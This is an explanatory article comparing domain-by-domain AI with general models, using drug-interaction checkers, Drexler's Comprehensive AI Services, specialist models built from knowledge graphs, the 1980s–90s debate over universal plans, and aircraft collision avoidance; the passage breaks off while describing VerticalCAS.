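# Building general competence one domain at a time: written specifications, pre-computed answers and the alternative of one general system

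## What does it mean to build competence one domain at a time?

Building competence one domain at a time is an approach to artificial intelligence in which developers choose many bounded fields of work, describe each in detail, and settle the correct answers, or a way to check answers, before anyone relies on the system. The system becomes broader as developers add more fields. The main alternative in 2026 is a single general model, which developers train on broad data and people use across many fields, as they do with the language models behind ChatGPT. Bounded systems are older. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers wrote separate programs for narrow jobs such as diagnosing infections (MYCIN) and configuring computer orders (XCON). People have long asked whether enough bounded systems would add up to something general, but there is no classic text on the question. Different people hold different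 premises of the argument, and they often use the same words for different things.

A domain is a bounded set of tasks with stated situations, actions and standards of success. A small example is checking whether a patient may take two medicines together. Each situation is a pair of medicines and a few facts about the patient. The actions are grades of advice, from "no special precautions" to avoiding the pair. The standard of success is harder to write down. A specification is an explicit written statement of what counts as a correct or acceptable result.

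For medicines, part of a specification already exists. Enzymes of the cytochrome P450 (CYP) family break down many drugs, and one drug can block the enzyme that clears another. The US drug regulator, the FDA, grades these blocking drugs, or inhibitors, by how much they increase a person's total exposure to a sensitive test drug, measured as the area under the curve of blood concentration over time. A strong inhibitor multiplies exposure by at least 5, a moderate one by at least 2 but less than 5, and a weak one by at least 1.25 but less than 2. A drug that an enzyme breaks down is a substrate of that enzyme, and it is sensitive if strong inhibitors multiply its exposure by at least 5.

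Hand-written knowledge is facts and rules that people put into a system, rather than patterns the system learns from data. The FDA's entries for single drugs are an example. They list the antibiotic clarithromycin as a strong inhibitor of the enzyme CYP3A, and the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin as a sensitive substrate of it.

A world model is an explicit description of how a domain behaves, which a person or a program uses to predict the effects of actions. Simcyp, a body simulator for drug developers, contains a world model that represents liver volume, blood flow and the abundance of each enzyme, and computes from them how far one drug will raise the level of another. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) accepts the simulator's predictions only within a narrow domain. They must be predictions of the average interaction, for a short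 list of CYP enzymes, in healthy Caucasian adults, and developers must already have checked the model against a clinical study. The opinion excludes interactions that involve transporters, the proteins that carry drugs across cell membranes, so it would not cover a new drug that shared a transporter with its inhibitor, as simvastatin does with clarithromycin in the FDA's table. It also excludes predictions of how much the interaction varies from person to person, because the simulator underestimated that variation by a factor of about two.

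General competence, finally, is good performance across many domains, including some that nobody prepared for.

### Rule-based programs and trained models

An expert system is a program that applies a store of hand-written rules to the problems of one domain. It has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules. The inference engine is general-purpose code that applies the rules to the facts, and it contains no pharmacology at all. For the clarithromycin question the knowledge base needs three lines:

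- Clarithromycin is a strong inhibitor of CYP3A.
- Simvastatin is a sensitive substrate of CYP3A.
- If drug A is a strong inhibitor of an enzyme, and drug B is a sensitive substrate of the same enzyme, then A raises exposure to B at least fivefold.

The engine can run in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts, matches them to the "if" part of the rule, and adds the conclusion to its store. In backward chaining, it starts from a conclusion that someone wants to test and searches for facts that would establish it. Either way, the program can print the facts and the rule behind its warning, and a pharmacist who disagrees can correct one line without changing the rest.

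Noor and Assiri (2022), in *A Rule-Based Inference Framework to Explore and Explain the Biological Related Mechanisms*, built a program of this sort with six rules, which a clinician validated, and a large graph of facts about drugs and genes from public databases. They tested it on irinotecan, a cancer drug, and levofloxacin, an antibiotic. The program used backward chaining to trace a possible interaction to one enzyme and one transporter. Levofloxacin inhibits both, according to the graph, and both act on irinotecan. Nobody had reported the interaction in patients, so the case shows reasoning that a reader can inspect but not whether the conclusion is true. Current hospital software keeps the same two parts separate. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a guide from a standards body for health data, recommends rule engines that can run rules in a language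 designed for clinical experts to read and write.

A model trained on data has no such division. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its examples well, and whatever the model has picked up about clarithromycin is spread through those numbers. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of system on the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients. The lists were run through UpToDate's interaction checker, which works from curated rules, and through ChatGPT-5, which was instructed to report only major or contraindicated interactions. ChatGPT-5 produced 726 alerts, and UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of them. Among the 84 patients for whom UpToDate found a serious interaction, the two systems agreed little better than chance on whether it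 was major or contraindicated (Cohen's kappa was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Those figures do not show which system was right. The researchers used UpToDate as a comparator, not as the truth, rule-based checkers can miss interactions missing from their databases, and the model was a year old when the results appeared. When the two systems disagree, a pharmacist can look up the checker's entry and its evidence grade. The model may offer an explanation, but there is no underlying entry for her to correct.

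### Three versions of the idea

Building AI one domain at a time can mean any of three arrangements, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

In the oldest arrangement, people write the rules that produce the answers. HL7 gives an example that clinical experts wrote for patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), one of a group of painkillers that includes diclofenac. If the NSAID is topical diclofenac, the advice is "no special precautions", because little of it reaches the blood. Otherwise, if the patient also takes a proton pump inhibitor or misoprostol, which may protect against stomach bleeding, the advice is to assess the risk and act if necessary. Otherwise, if the patient is over 65, has a history of ulcers or upper gastrointestinal bleeding, or takes certain other medicines such as systemic corticosteroids, the advice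 is to use the two drugs together only if the benefit outweighs the risk. Experts chose all of these outcomes, including the debatable ones. For example, an eighty-year-old with an old ulcer who takes a proton pump inhibitor gets the milder advice, because the condition about proton pump inhibitors comes before the one about age and ulcers.

People can also write only the standard and let any source produce the answers, such as a laboratory test, a simulator, a language model or a pharmacist. Drug regulation comes close to this. EMA's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024), the European text of an international standard, sets out how companies should investigate whether a new drug interacts with others. It covers laboratory experiments, clinical studies and predictive models, and allows alternative approaches that a company can justify. EMA took a similar approach when it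 accepted Simcyp. It compared the software's predictions with 220 clinical studies and left technical verification of the calculations outside its opinion. Where two drugs compete for the same enzyme, the predicted exposure ratios were about 6 percent too high on average, with an imprecision of 18 percent.

When nobody can state a general standard, a panel of experts can still agree on the right answer to each case, though the resulting answer key covers only those cases. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* scored five language models and a group of hospital pharmacists against an expert consensus on 91 prescribing-error scenarios in 40 clinical vignettes.

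Confining a learned system to one domain narrows what it handles, but does not supply a rule that anyone can read or a standard that anyone has written. The review *Immunological Drug–Drug Interactions in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* reports that DrugGPT, a language model adapted to questions about medicines, does better than general-purpose models on drug-safety tasks, but cautions that language models still generate plausible falsehoods. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who favour specialised systems, make the same distinction in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They expect the builders of a protein-folding system to need less and less knowledge of proteins, while the system still gains from working on proteins alone.

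Real products mix these arrangements. DrugGPT draws on DrugBank, a curated database of drugs, so its learned part relies partly on hand-written knowledge. Anyone assessing a claim about "domain-specific AI" needs to check whether the learned part or the hand-written knowledge produced the result.

### Stored answers and answers on demand

Under any of the three arrangements, answers can be worked out and stored before anyone needs them (pre-computation) or worked out when the question arrives (run-time inference).

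DrugBank stores answers for pairs of drugs. The 2014 version that *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* examined held 12,128 interactions, including a warning that omeprazole, a stomach medicine, may make clopidogrel less effective. A program only has to look up the pair, and an expert can review each entry before anyone uses it. But a missing pair may mean either that the two drugs are safe together or that nobody has checked. Even well-studied areas have many gaps. The EMA's test set for Simcyp includes 19 drugs that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down and 12 that inhibit it, which would make 228 combinations, but it has clinical data on only 54.

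The FDA's table has one entry for each drug, so a reader or a program has to combine two entries to get an answer about clarithromycin with simvastatin. Adding a row for a new drug therefore yields an answer about that drug with each drug already in the table. *Extracting drug-enzyme relation from literature as evidence for drug drug interaction* notes that this kind of linking may detect interactions that no article states. Linking also produces mistakes. According to the review *Computational Advances in Drug Safety*, D3, a system with nine rules for nine mechanisms of interaction, had a recall of 85 percent and a precision of 61 percent on a random collection of drug pairs, meaning that it explained most of the real interactions, but roughly four in ten of the interactions it inferred were false alarms. An expert can check every answer when the answers are stored, but with inference the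 expert can check the facts, the rules and a sample of the conclusions.

Most working systems do some of their work in advance and some on request. For example, Noor and Assiri built their graph of facts once, offline, but chained the facts together only when someone named a pair of drugs.

A program also cannot infer interactions that its rules don't cover. The FDA calls its table a guide, not a comprehensive list, and leaves out interactions that do not involve enzymes or transporters. One of these is warfarin with an NSAID. HL7 attributes the danger to the painkiller's effect on blood platelets and to the ulcers it can cause. A program with only the enzyme rule would return no warning for that pair, and a user could easily assume the combination was safe. Researchers use the term "brittleness" for a sharp drop in performance just outside the cases a system was built for.

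### Doing many tasks and learning new ones

"General" is as ambiguous as "domain-specific". Goldfeder and colleagues sort the popular definitions of artificial general intelligence along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter is at the "do" end of the first axis because it describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet is at the "learn" end because he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills.

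One of these abilities can easily exist without the other. A drug interaction checker with thousands of entries outperforms a first-year pharmacy student at checking pairs of drugs, but the student can learn in an afternoon about a type of interaction that the checker's authors never entered.

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim at learning, and to measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They object that the "do" definitions are impractical because a tester would have to examine the system on everything, and the list of things keeps growing. Their own measure only partly solves this problem. Somebody must still choose which new tasks to time the system on, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

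A finite set of domains can meet the "do" sense almost by construction. If people list N tasks, write a specification for each, and build something that satisfies each specification, the resulting collection does everything on the list. Under this definition, the only obstacles are the labour, which might be enormous, and the need for a list that people can actually write, which rules out "anything at all".

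When task N+1 arrives, people must notice the gap, write a new specification and build to it, because none of the N existing systems has the job of producing a missing competence. The ICH M12 guideline, for example, excludes oligonucleotides, small interfering RNAs and peptides, which are all newer types of medicine. A checker built strictly to that guideline would gain no competence with them until somebody wrote another standard. Such an arrangement adapts only as fast as a committee can write standards. For ICH M12, the EMA opened public consultation in July 2022 and adopted the final text in May 2024.

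A defender of the domain-by-domain route can reply, first, that some cases are less novel than others. In a domain with a good world model, a newly licensed drug may need one new row of data, after which the program can answer questions about it that nobody has asked before. Goldfeder and colleagues value world models for a related reason, because a system that can simulate outcomes can plan for tasks it has not practised. However, they mean models that a system learns from data. A domain's world model helps much more with new cases than with new kinds of case, as warfarin shows.

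The bolder reply is to add a domain whose task is to write new domains. That component would supply the missing ability. But a domain's situations must by definition be stated in advance, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that here, since they would be all the fields that no one has yet described. Either the new component is a general learner labelled as a specialist, or people are still doing the learning.

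## Why might many bounded domains add up to general competence?

The argument that many bounded domains could add up to general competence needs five premises:

1. Useful work divides into domains that people can list.
2. People can write down the knowledge that each domain requires.
3. Developers can compute a domain's answers in advance, or can at least settle in advance how to check them.
4. Developers can join the domains, so that a task that crosses several of them still gets a sound result.
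5. The joined system is cheaper or safer than one general system.

Some failures would do more damage than others. If nobody can write down the knowledge of one field, the collection has a gap there but stays useful elsewhere. If developers cannot join the domains, every task that needs more than one of them suffers. If the joined system is neither cheaper nor safer, it might still work, but few people would have a reason to build it.

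### Who holds which premise

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) makes the most direct case for dividing work into domains in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that a company can do things no employee could do alone because its employees learn different skills at the same time, and that this works because many bodies of knowledge hardly depend on one another. Someone who coordinates organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations in a chemical plant, for example, needs to know only a little of each. But Drexler expects domains to overlap. A system that translates chemistry textbooks, for instance, would benefit from modules trained on mathematics. His scheme also doesn't require a complete list of domains, because it includes a way to add missing ones.

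Douglas Lenat, who began the Cyc project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, held the strongest form of the premise about written knowledge because he thought content was the bottleneck in AI. Drexler does not hold the premise. He points out that translation systems learn from tens of millions of sentence pairs, without anyone having to write a formal specification of what it means to translate. Goldfeder and colleagues, who also favour specialised systems, do not hold it either. Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University take a middle position in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). They want explicit knowledge for every domain, but want software to extract most of it from text.

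Engineers who prove programs correct and regulators who set standards for drug studies rely on the premise about checking answers, though only for one kind of product at a time. Drexler wants developers to test each system before release. A released system need not keep learning, so people can use the same version that developers tested, but tests cover only a sample of what it will do. Belova and colleagues want a separate stage to check the answers themselves. They concede that the strongest results come from fields where a program can measure success, such as board games and formal proof, and that this is not possible in many open-world domains. Neither Drexler nor Belova and colleagues propose storing every answer in advance.

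Both Drexler and Belova's group think developers can join the domains using dedicated components. Drexler expects the main benefit to be greater safety, while Belova's group mainly expects lower energy use and cost. The Princeton group comes closest to holding all five premises, though it holds weaker versions of the two about written knowledge and checkable answers.

### Comprehensive AI Services

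Drexler offers Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself to become more capable. Much of his case concerns safety, but he also describes how limited systems could reach general capability.

A service is a task a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. The limits apply to the task, not to the knowledge the system uses. Drexler expects a very good translator to draw on chemistry, history and psychology, whereas a drug interaction checker holds only facts about drugs.

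Drexler explains how such services could cover all useful work by picturing a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers one region, like a tile on a floor. Broad services are large tiles, and a gap between tiles marks a service nobody has developed yet.

When a task arrives, the system has to find a service that can perform it. Drexler suggests comparing an embedding of the task with a stored embedding for each service. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent the meaning of something. Developers would train the task and service embeddings together so that a task's embedding is close to those of the services that can perform it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two arrows that point in random directions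 almost always have a cosine near 0, so a value well above 0 indicates a real resemblance.

Searches of this kind are fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor, and notes that Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. A large catalogue of services is therefore not an obstacle in itself. But a search for the nearest service always returns one, even when none is suitable. For a question about taking warfarin with a painkiller, the nearest might be a checker that covers only enzymes. The system also needs a way to decide when no service is near enough.

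Drexler describes two further layers of systems for tasks that the ordinary services don't cover. The first layer consists of metalearning systems, which developers have trained to learn new tasks. These cover a wide range of tasks, but the first client to need a new one has to wait and pay for data and training. The second layer consists of systems that carry out AI research and development. These cover an even wider range, at a higher cost, by searching through network designs, training algorithms and data sets for a combination that can do the task.

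Nearly all of the scheme's generality depends on these services that develop new services. Without them, the collection could do only what developers had prepared it for. Drexler accepts this, equating general artificial intelligence with an open-ended ability to provide new services. He uses "comprehensive" in CAIS to mean effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. By that definition, CAIS would include any service a general agent could offer, but the definition does not show that anyone can build such a comprehensive set.

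A short argument for the automation of AI research starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. Whatever people still do in AI research is a human task, so advances in AI will gradually automate that too. The conclusion follows, but the hypothesis is already close to what a sceptic would want proved.

Drexler's practical argument is better. To develop a service, someone must define its function, then design, build, test and release it, and improve it using feedback from users. None of these jobs requires competence at everything. By 2018, researchers had automated small parts of the work with programs that searched for better network designs and training procedures. People still had to define what those programs searched through, and Drexler expected this to depend on human insight for some time.

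This partly answers the worry that a domain for writing new domains must either be a general learner under another name or rely on hidden human work. Drexler can accept that the development process as a whole is a general learner and deny that any one part of it has to be. He also argues that a released AI system can do its job without learning anything more, just as an expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. But some parts of development may not be bounded. His list of development tasks includes interpreting people's requests and modelling their concerns. In a field that nobody has described, those tasks may be as open-ended as the original problem.

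### Specialist models trained on explicit knowledge

Belova and colleagues begin with the claim that a system should learn the concepts of a field before generalising from them. They argue that general language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out exact languages and ways to check results. Researchers can test that argument again on each new generation of general models.

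They propose to give other fields something similar, which they call an abstraction: an explicit representation of a field's concepts and how they relate. It may be a formal language or a set of physical equations, but their main example is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples. "Clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A" would be one triple, and "CYP3A – breaks down – simvastatin" would be another. They build a specialist model from such a graph in four steps:

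1. People collect a modest amount of reliable text, such as textbooks and research articles, and write or obtain a small seed graph that shows how the field uses each relation.
2. An extraction program called GraphMERT learns from the seed graph and the text, then proposes new triples. Each one keeps a link to the text that supports it.
3. Another program follows paths through the enlarged graph and turns them into exercises. The two triples above form a two-step path, which could become a question about why simvastatin builds up in a patient who takes clarithromycin.
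4. Developers train a small language model on the exercises. In a further round of training, they can reward the model when its reasoning follows the right path through the graph.

"Small" here means roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) describes the leading example, a medical model called QwQ-Med-3. Its developers used a medical knowledge graph to generate more than 24,000 exercises with worked reasoning, then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on them. They report that QwQ-Med-3 beat leading general models on a medical test they designed themselves.

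The approach is a hybrid in which people write the seed graph, software extends it, and a trained network produces the answers. If QwQ-Med-3 does well, that is evidence for training on well-organised knowledge, but not evidence that hand-written rules could do the same job. The graph also serves as the answer key, so if it contains a false triple, the network learns the error from the exercises and is rewarded for repeating it. Belova and colleagues therefore want developers to audit the graph before they generate any exercises.

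The proposal connects the specialists through an orchestrator, which is itself a small language model but has broader training. It interprets the request, asks for missing details, splits the task into parts, and decides which specialists to call and in what order. A question about diabetic kidney disease might need specialists in diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. The drug specialist may have to wait for the diagnosis and an assessment of kidney function before it can check whether a medicine is safe. The specialists can also query one another. A final stage combines their findings, looks for contradictions, and checks the result against clinical guidelines, simulations or formal proofs, depending on the field. If too much remains uncertain, it can pass the case to a human expert.

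In this arrangement, the orchestrator needs more breadth than any specialist. If it misses the legal side of a question about a new drug, it never calls the legal specialist, however good that specialist is. It can also call only the specialists that exist. To add a field, people have to find the texts and the seed graph and repeat the four steps. Belova and colleagues imagine thousands of specialists. Software would do much of the work, and they expect the collection to approach the breadth of a general system as it grows.

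Belova and colleagues' argument about cost is mainly about running the models. They cite an estimate that answering queries takes up 80 to 90 percent of all AI computing, and small models need less energy per query. A laptop running a model with 8 billion parameters answers a prompt of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in about 0.4 seconds at 7 watts, using about 3 joules. A long query to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, uses an estimated 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers. They warn against dividing one figure by the other, because the long query has 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. The same query uses only about 7 watt-hours on Microsoft's servers, so the choice of host makes a fourfold difference. None of these figures covers an orchestrated system, in which one question may require running several specialist models, an exchange between them and a final check.

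They express the overall aim as a formula for the best model, M*:

M* = the model M that maximises P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M))

P is the model's performance on a defined set of tasks, E is the energy it uses over its lifetime, C is its economic cost, and λ is a weight for the constraints of a particular deployment. Belova and colleagues say they want models that are sufficient for the task, but the formula sets no minimum for performance. Suppose a job needs a score of 80. A model that scores 90 at a total cost of 10 has a ratio of 9, so it ranks below a model that scores 50 at a total cost of 2, which has a ratio of 25. The formula also doesn't count anything a general model can do outside the defined tasks.

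### One training run for many tasks

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and critics have since objected that it left out foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. The omission matters because developers can spread the cost of training a general model across all its uses. If every task needs its own model, trained from scratch, they pay the full training cost each time.

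Suppose training a separate model for each task costs s, training a foundation model costs F, and adapting the foundation model to a task costs a. For N tasks, the separate models cost Ns and the foundation model costs F + Na, so the foundation model is cheaper once N exceeds F / (s − a). If F is 1,000, s is 50 and a is 1, the foundation model becomes cheaper at the 21st task. At 500 tasks, the separate models cost 25,000 and the foundation model costs 1,500.

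A foundation model also changes the pace of automation. With separate models, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and work slowly down the list. With a foundation model, they get little until they have spent most of the 1,000, and can then automate hundreds of tasks in quick succession. Only a few companies can afford the upfront cost, so many specialised products would depend on a few base models.

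A defender can reply that Drexler never required developers to train each service from scratch. He acknowledged the criticism that his scheme might have high development costs, and suggested that when no service quite fits a task, developers could fine-tune a network that already performs a similar one. His scheme also allows for broad services, and a foundation model could be a very broad service or a tool that the development services use.

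His doubts about broad training are harder to defend. He expected diminishing returns from applying a single system to the full range of human knowledge, and pointed out that skills are hard to transfer even between similar games. He pictured many copies of one system sharing the cost of training. If N self-driving cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. Foundation models instead spread the cost across different tasks.

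One of Drexler's own examples suggested that a single system could cover several domains. Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, with no more parameters than its network for one pair, and the results came reasonably close to those of the best single-pair networks. Another of his examples is a translation network that passes fragments of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, which took on different specialities during training. Drexler counts this as support for specialisation, which it is, but the specialities arose inside one system that Google trained as a whole, without anyone having to list the domains first.

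The defender can reply more strongly that a large general model is expensive to run for a simple job. Suppose a small specialist costs 1 unit less to run for every thousand queries. If the foundation model already exists, and training a separate specialist costs 50 while adapting the foundation model costs 1, the specialist pays off after 49,000 queries, which a busy service would reach quickly. But developers can also adapt the foundation model and then compress it into a small model for the one task. If that costs 5 in total, it pays off after 4,000 queries. Running costs are therefore a weak reason to train specialists separately, though they are a good reason to use them.

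QwQ-Med-3 fits this pattern. Belova and colleagues say that developers entering a new field would not begin by training a large general model. The developers of QwQ-Med-3 did not have to, because QwQ-32B already existed. The knowledge graph may well have made the model better at medicine, but the model's ability to read a question and write an answer came mostly from QwQ-32B.

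## How many answers can be computed in advance?

DrugBank can store its answers because a pair of drugs is easy to look up. A robot's situation depends on many facts and changes with every action. In the late 1980s, researchers in planning, the branch of AI about choosing sequences of actions, debated whether developers could still store the right action for every situation a robot might meet.

### Universal plans

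A conventional plan is a list of steps from a known starting point to a goal. If something unexpected happens partway through, the remaining steps may no longer work. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a "universal plan" with no fixed starting point. Developers describe what each action does and state the goal, and a program works out in advance how the robot should react to each situation it might encounter. The robot then only has to read its sensors, find the matching reaction and carry it out.

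Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that a complete plan of this kind would usually be far too big. He defined a universal plan as a function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions, which are actions the robot can carry out immediately. Working out what to do at run time doesn't count as a primitive action, so the definition excludes it.

Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read yes or no, and that every combination of readings is possible. That gives 2^n situations. If the robot always takes exactly one of four actions, a table that stores the action for each situation needs 2 bits per entry, or 2 × 2^n bits in total. The table takes about 262 kilobytes with 20 sensors and about 288 petabytes (288 million gigabytes) with 60.

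Developers could compress some of these tables. For example, one line is enough if the right action is the same everywhere. But a compressed table is also a string of bits, and there aren't enough short strings for all the possible tables. There are 2^L ways to fill in a table of L bits, but fewer than 2^(L−9) strings that are at least 10 bits shorter. So any compression method saves 10 bits or more on fewer than one table in 500.

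Ginsberg made the same point about electronic circuits. He considered circuits made of gates, each with two inputs and one output. There are 16 possible types of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or any other gate. For a robot with four actions, two output wires can carry the choice, so there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+2) circuits with g gates. There are 4^(2^n) possible tables. Setting the two numbers equal gives a rough minimum for the gates that a typical table needs:

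| Sensors | Situations | Full table | Gates for a typical table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 bytes | about 110 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 262 kilobytes | about 59,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 275 gigabytes | about 30 billion |
| 60 | about 1.2 quintillion | 288 petabytes | about 20 quadrillion |

Simplifying the actions hardly helps. Ginsberg pointed out that even a circuit that only decides whether the robot should act needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

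Ginsberg also doubted that tables for real situations would be much simpler than the typical table. Schoppers had described a robot that stacks blocks while a baby wanders around, sometimes knocking them down or moving them. Ginsberg imagined doing the job himself. If the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both together or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice could depend on where the baby was and even whose baby it was. A table that covered all this would need many more columns than one that recorded only the positions of the blocks.

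Ginsberg objected to preparing for everything, but not to preparing for likely events or even "vaguely likely" ones. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action in every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. A robot with the second kind still needs a way to plan when it finds no stored answer.

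### Structure, caches and variables

The counting argument is about tables in general, most of which look random. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same argument would rule out vision, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an impossibly large circuit. Vision is possible because images have structure, and he expected everyday activity to have structure too.

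Chapman tested this on stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which Ginsberg had offered as a hard problem. Nine blocks have more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. He wrote a program called Blockhead that could copy any stack of labelled blocks, and demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. The circuit that chose Blockhead's actions had 152 gates.

Blockhead managed with so few because it ignored almost everything. It had a small number of visual markers, which it moved around the scene. To free a block from under a pile, it moved one marker to the top of the pile, put whatever was there on the table, and repeated this until the block was clear, without needing to know which blocks were in the way. The markers also gave it a simple memory, so it could respond differently to scenes that looked the same.

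The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which found blocks, compared labels and moved the markers. In Chapman's program, this part read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, without processing images. Ginsberg had already complained that a universal plan can look small if its sensors do the difficult work. At the extreme, a sensor could report "take action 1 now". Blockhead's visual operations are much more general than that, but a fair measure of its size would count them. Chapman also accepted that Pengi, a more serious program with the same design, was specific to one domain, did not improve with practice, and could not handle some kinds of new situation.

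Schoppers (1989) defended his plans as a compromise. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* describes them as caches, which store results that a system is likely to need again. A cache uses more memory so that the robot can respond faster. Each entry holds a reaction for a whole class of situations, so the cache needs fewer entries than there are situations.

Five years later, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) estimated how much this saves. Without such classes, an average plan grows roughly as w / log w, where w is the number of possible world states. That is nearly as fast as w itself. In a Blocks World of N blocks, w is about N^N, but Schoppers's universal plans for that world grow only as N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. These are rates of growth rather than exact sizes, but the gap widens quickly as N increases.

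The saving comes from variables. A rule such as "if any block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table" covers every possible x, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each block. The rule about inhibitors and substrates in a drug interaction checker works in the same way, since A and B can stand for any two drugs. Schoppers's general formula says that a plan that uses variables should grow roughly as

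(w / log w)^(1/k), with k = log_p(p + (b − 1)v)

Here each action has p conditions, v of which introduce a new variable, and each variable can stand for any of b things. If v is 0, the exponent is 1 and the number of entries stays the same. If p is 3, v is 1 and b is 45, the exponent is about 0.29, so a plan that would otherwise need a trillion entries needs about 2,700.

That very large saving depends on the domain. Variables help when the same response is right for many different objects, but in the middle of a chess game, as Ginsberg noted, moving one piece one square can change the best move completely.

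### A limit on small, fast plans

Neither side had proved whether structure would be enough in general. Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), proved that it would not, on the widely accepted assumption that the "polynomial hierarchy" does not collapse. They considered universal plans that are small, meaning that their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the domain's description, such as its cube, and fast in the same sense. They showed that for some domains, no such plan will always get a robot to the goal eventually when the goal is reachable.

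The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard computational problems. It would collapse if every class above a certain level were no harder than that level. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that it does not collapse.

The proof uses a puzzle called 3SAT, which has a set of yes/no variables and a list of conditions on up to three variables each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Solving it means deciding whether any choice of values satisfies every condition at once. No one knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly. For each number of variables, n, Jonsson and Bäckström built a single planning domain with a single goal. Each puzzle corresponds to a different starting situation in that domain, and the robot can reach the goal only if the puzzle has a solution. It never needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps. A small, fast universal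 plan for the domain would therefore let a computer quickly solve every 3SAT puzzle with n variables. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had shown in 1982 that the hierarchy would collapse if plans this small and fast existed for every n.

This result holds however long developers spend preparing the plan, because the crib sheet could take any amount of work to write. The difficult domains are also easy to describe, since their rules fit in a short file and each action has at most two preconditions. Ginsberg had shown only that most tables are too irregular to compress, but Jonsson and Bäckström showed that even a domain with short, exact rules may have no compact set of ready answers, and that Schoppers's variables can't change this.

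Developers can easily construct a working plan if it doesn't have to be both small and fast. They can store an enormous table, arranged so that the robot finds its entry quickly. Or they can store a short, ordinary planning program that finds a shortest route from the current situation, takes the first step, and starts again, though it may run for a very long time.

The result also leaves many domains where universal plans are practical. If a program can quickly find the shortest solution to any problem in a domain, it can serve as a small, fast universal plan for that domain. But developers have to examine each domain to know whether a universal plan is practical there, because they can't tell from the length of its rules. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) returned to the limit on universal plans in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* and examined randomised methods as a way to address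 it.

### A computed table in the cockpit

Developers have computed answers in advance for a real job, avoiding collisions between aircraft. For decades, large airliners have carried TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. According to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013), TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines, then applies many hand-written rules that allow for poor sensor readings and changes of course. The rules were hard to write and are hard to change. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

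The US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a replacement, ACAS X, in 2009. Its developers write a model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties, rather than rules about when to climb. A computer then works out the best advisory for each situation. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents a simplified version called VerticalCAS, which makes the steps easy to follow.

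The developers first divide the possible encounters into a grid. VerticalCAS describes an encounter by the other aircraft's relative altitude (65 values), the vertical speeds of both aircraft (39 values each), the seconds until the two lose horizontal separation (41 values), and the previous advisory (9 values). The grid therefore has about 36 million states.

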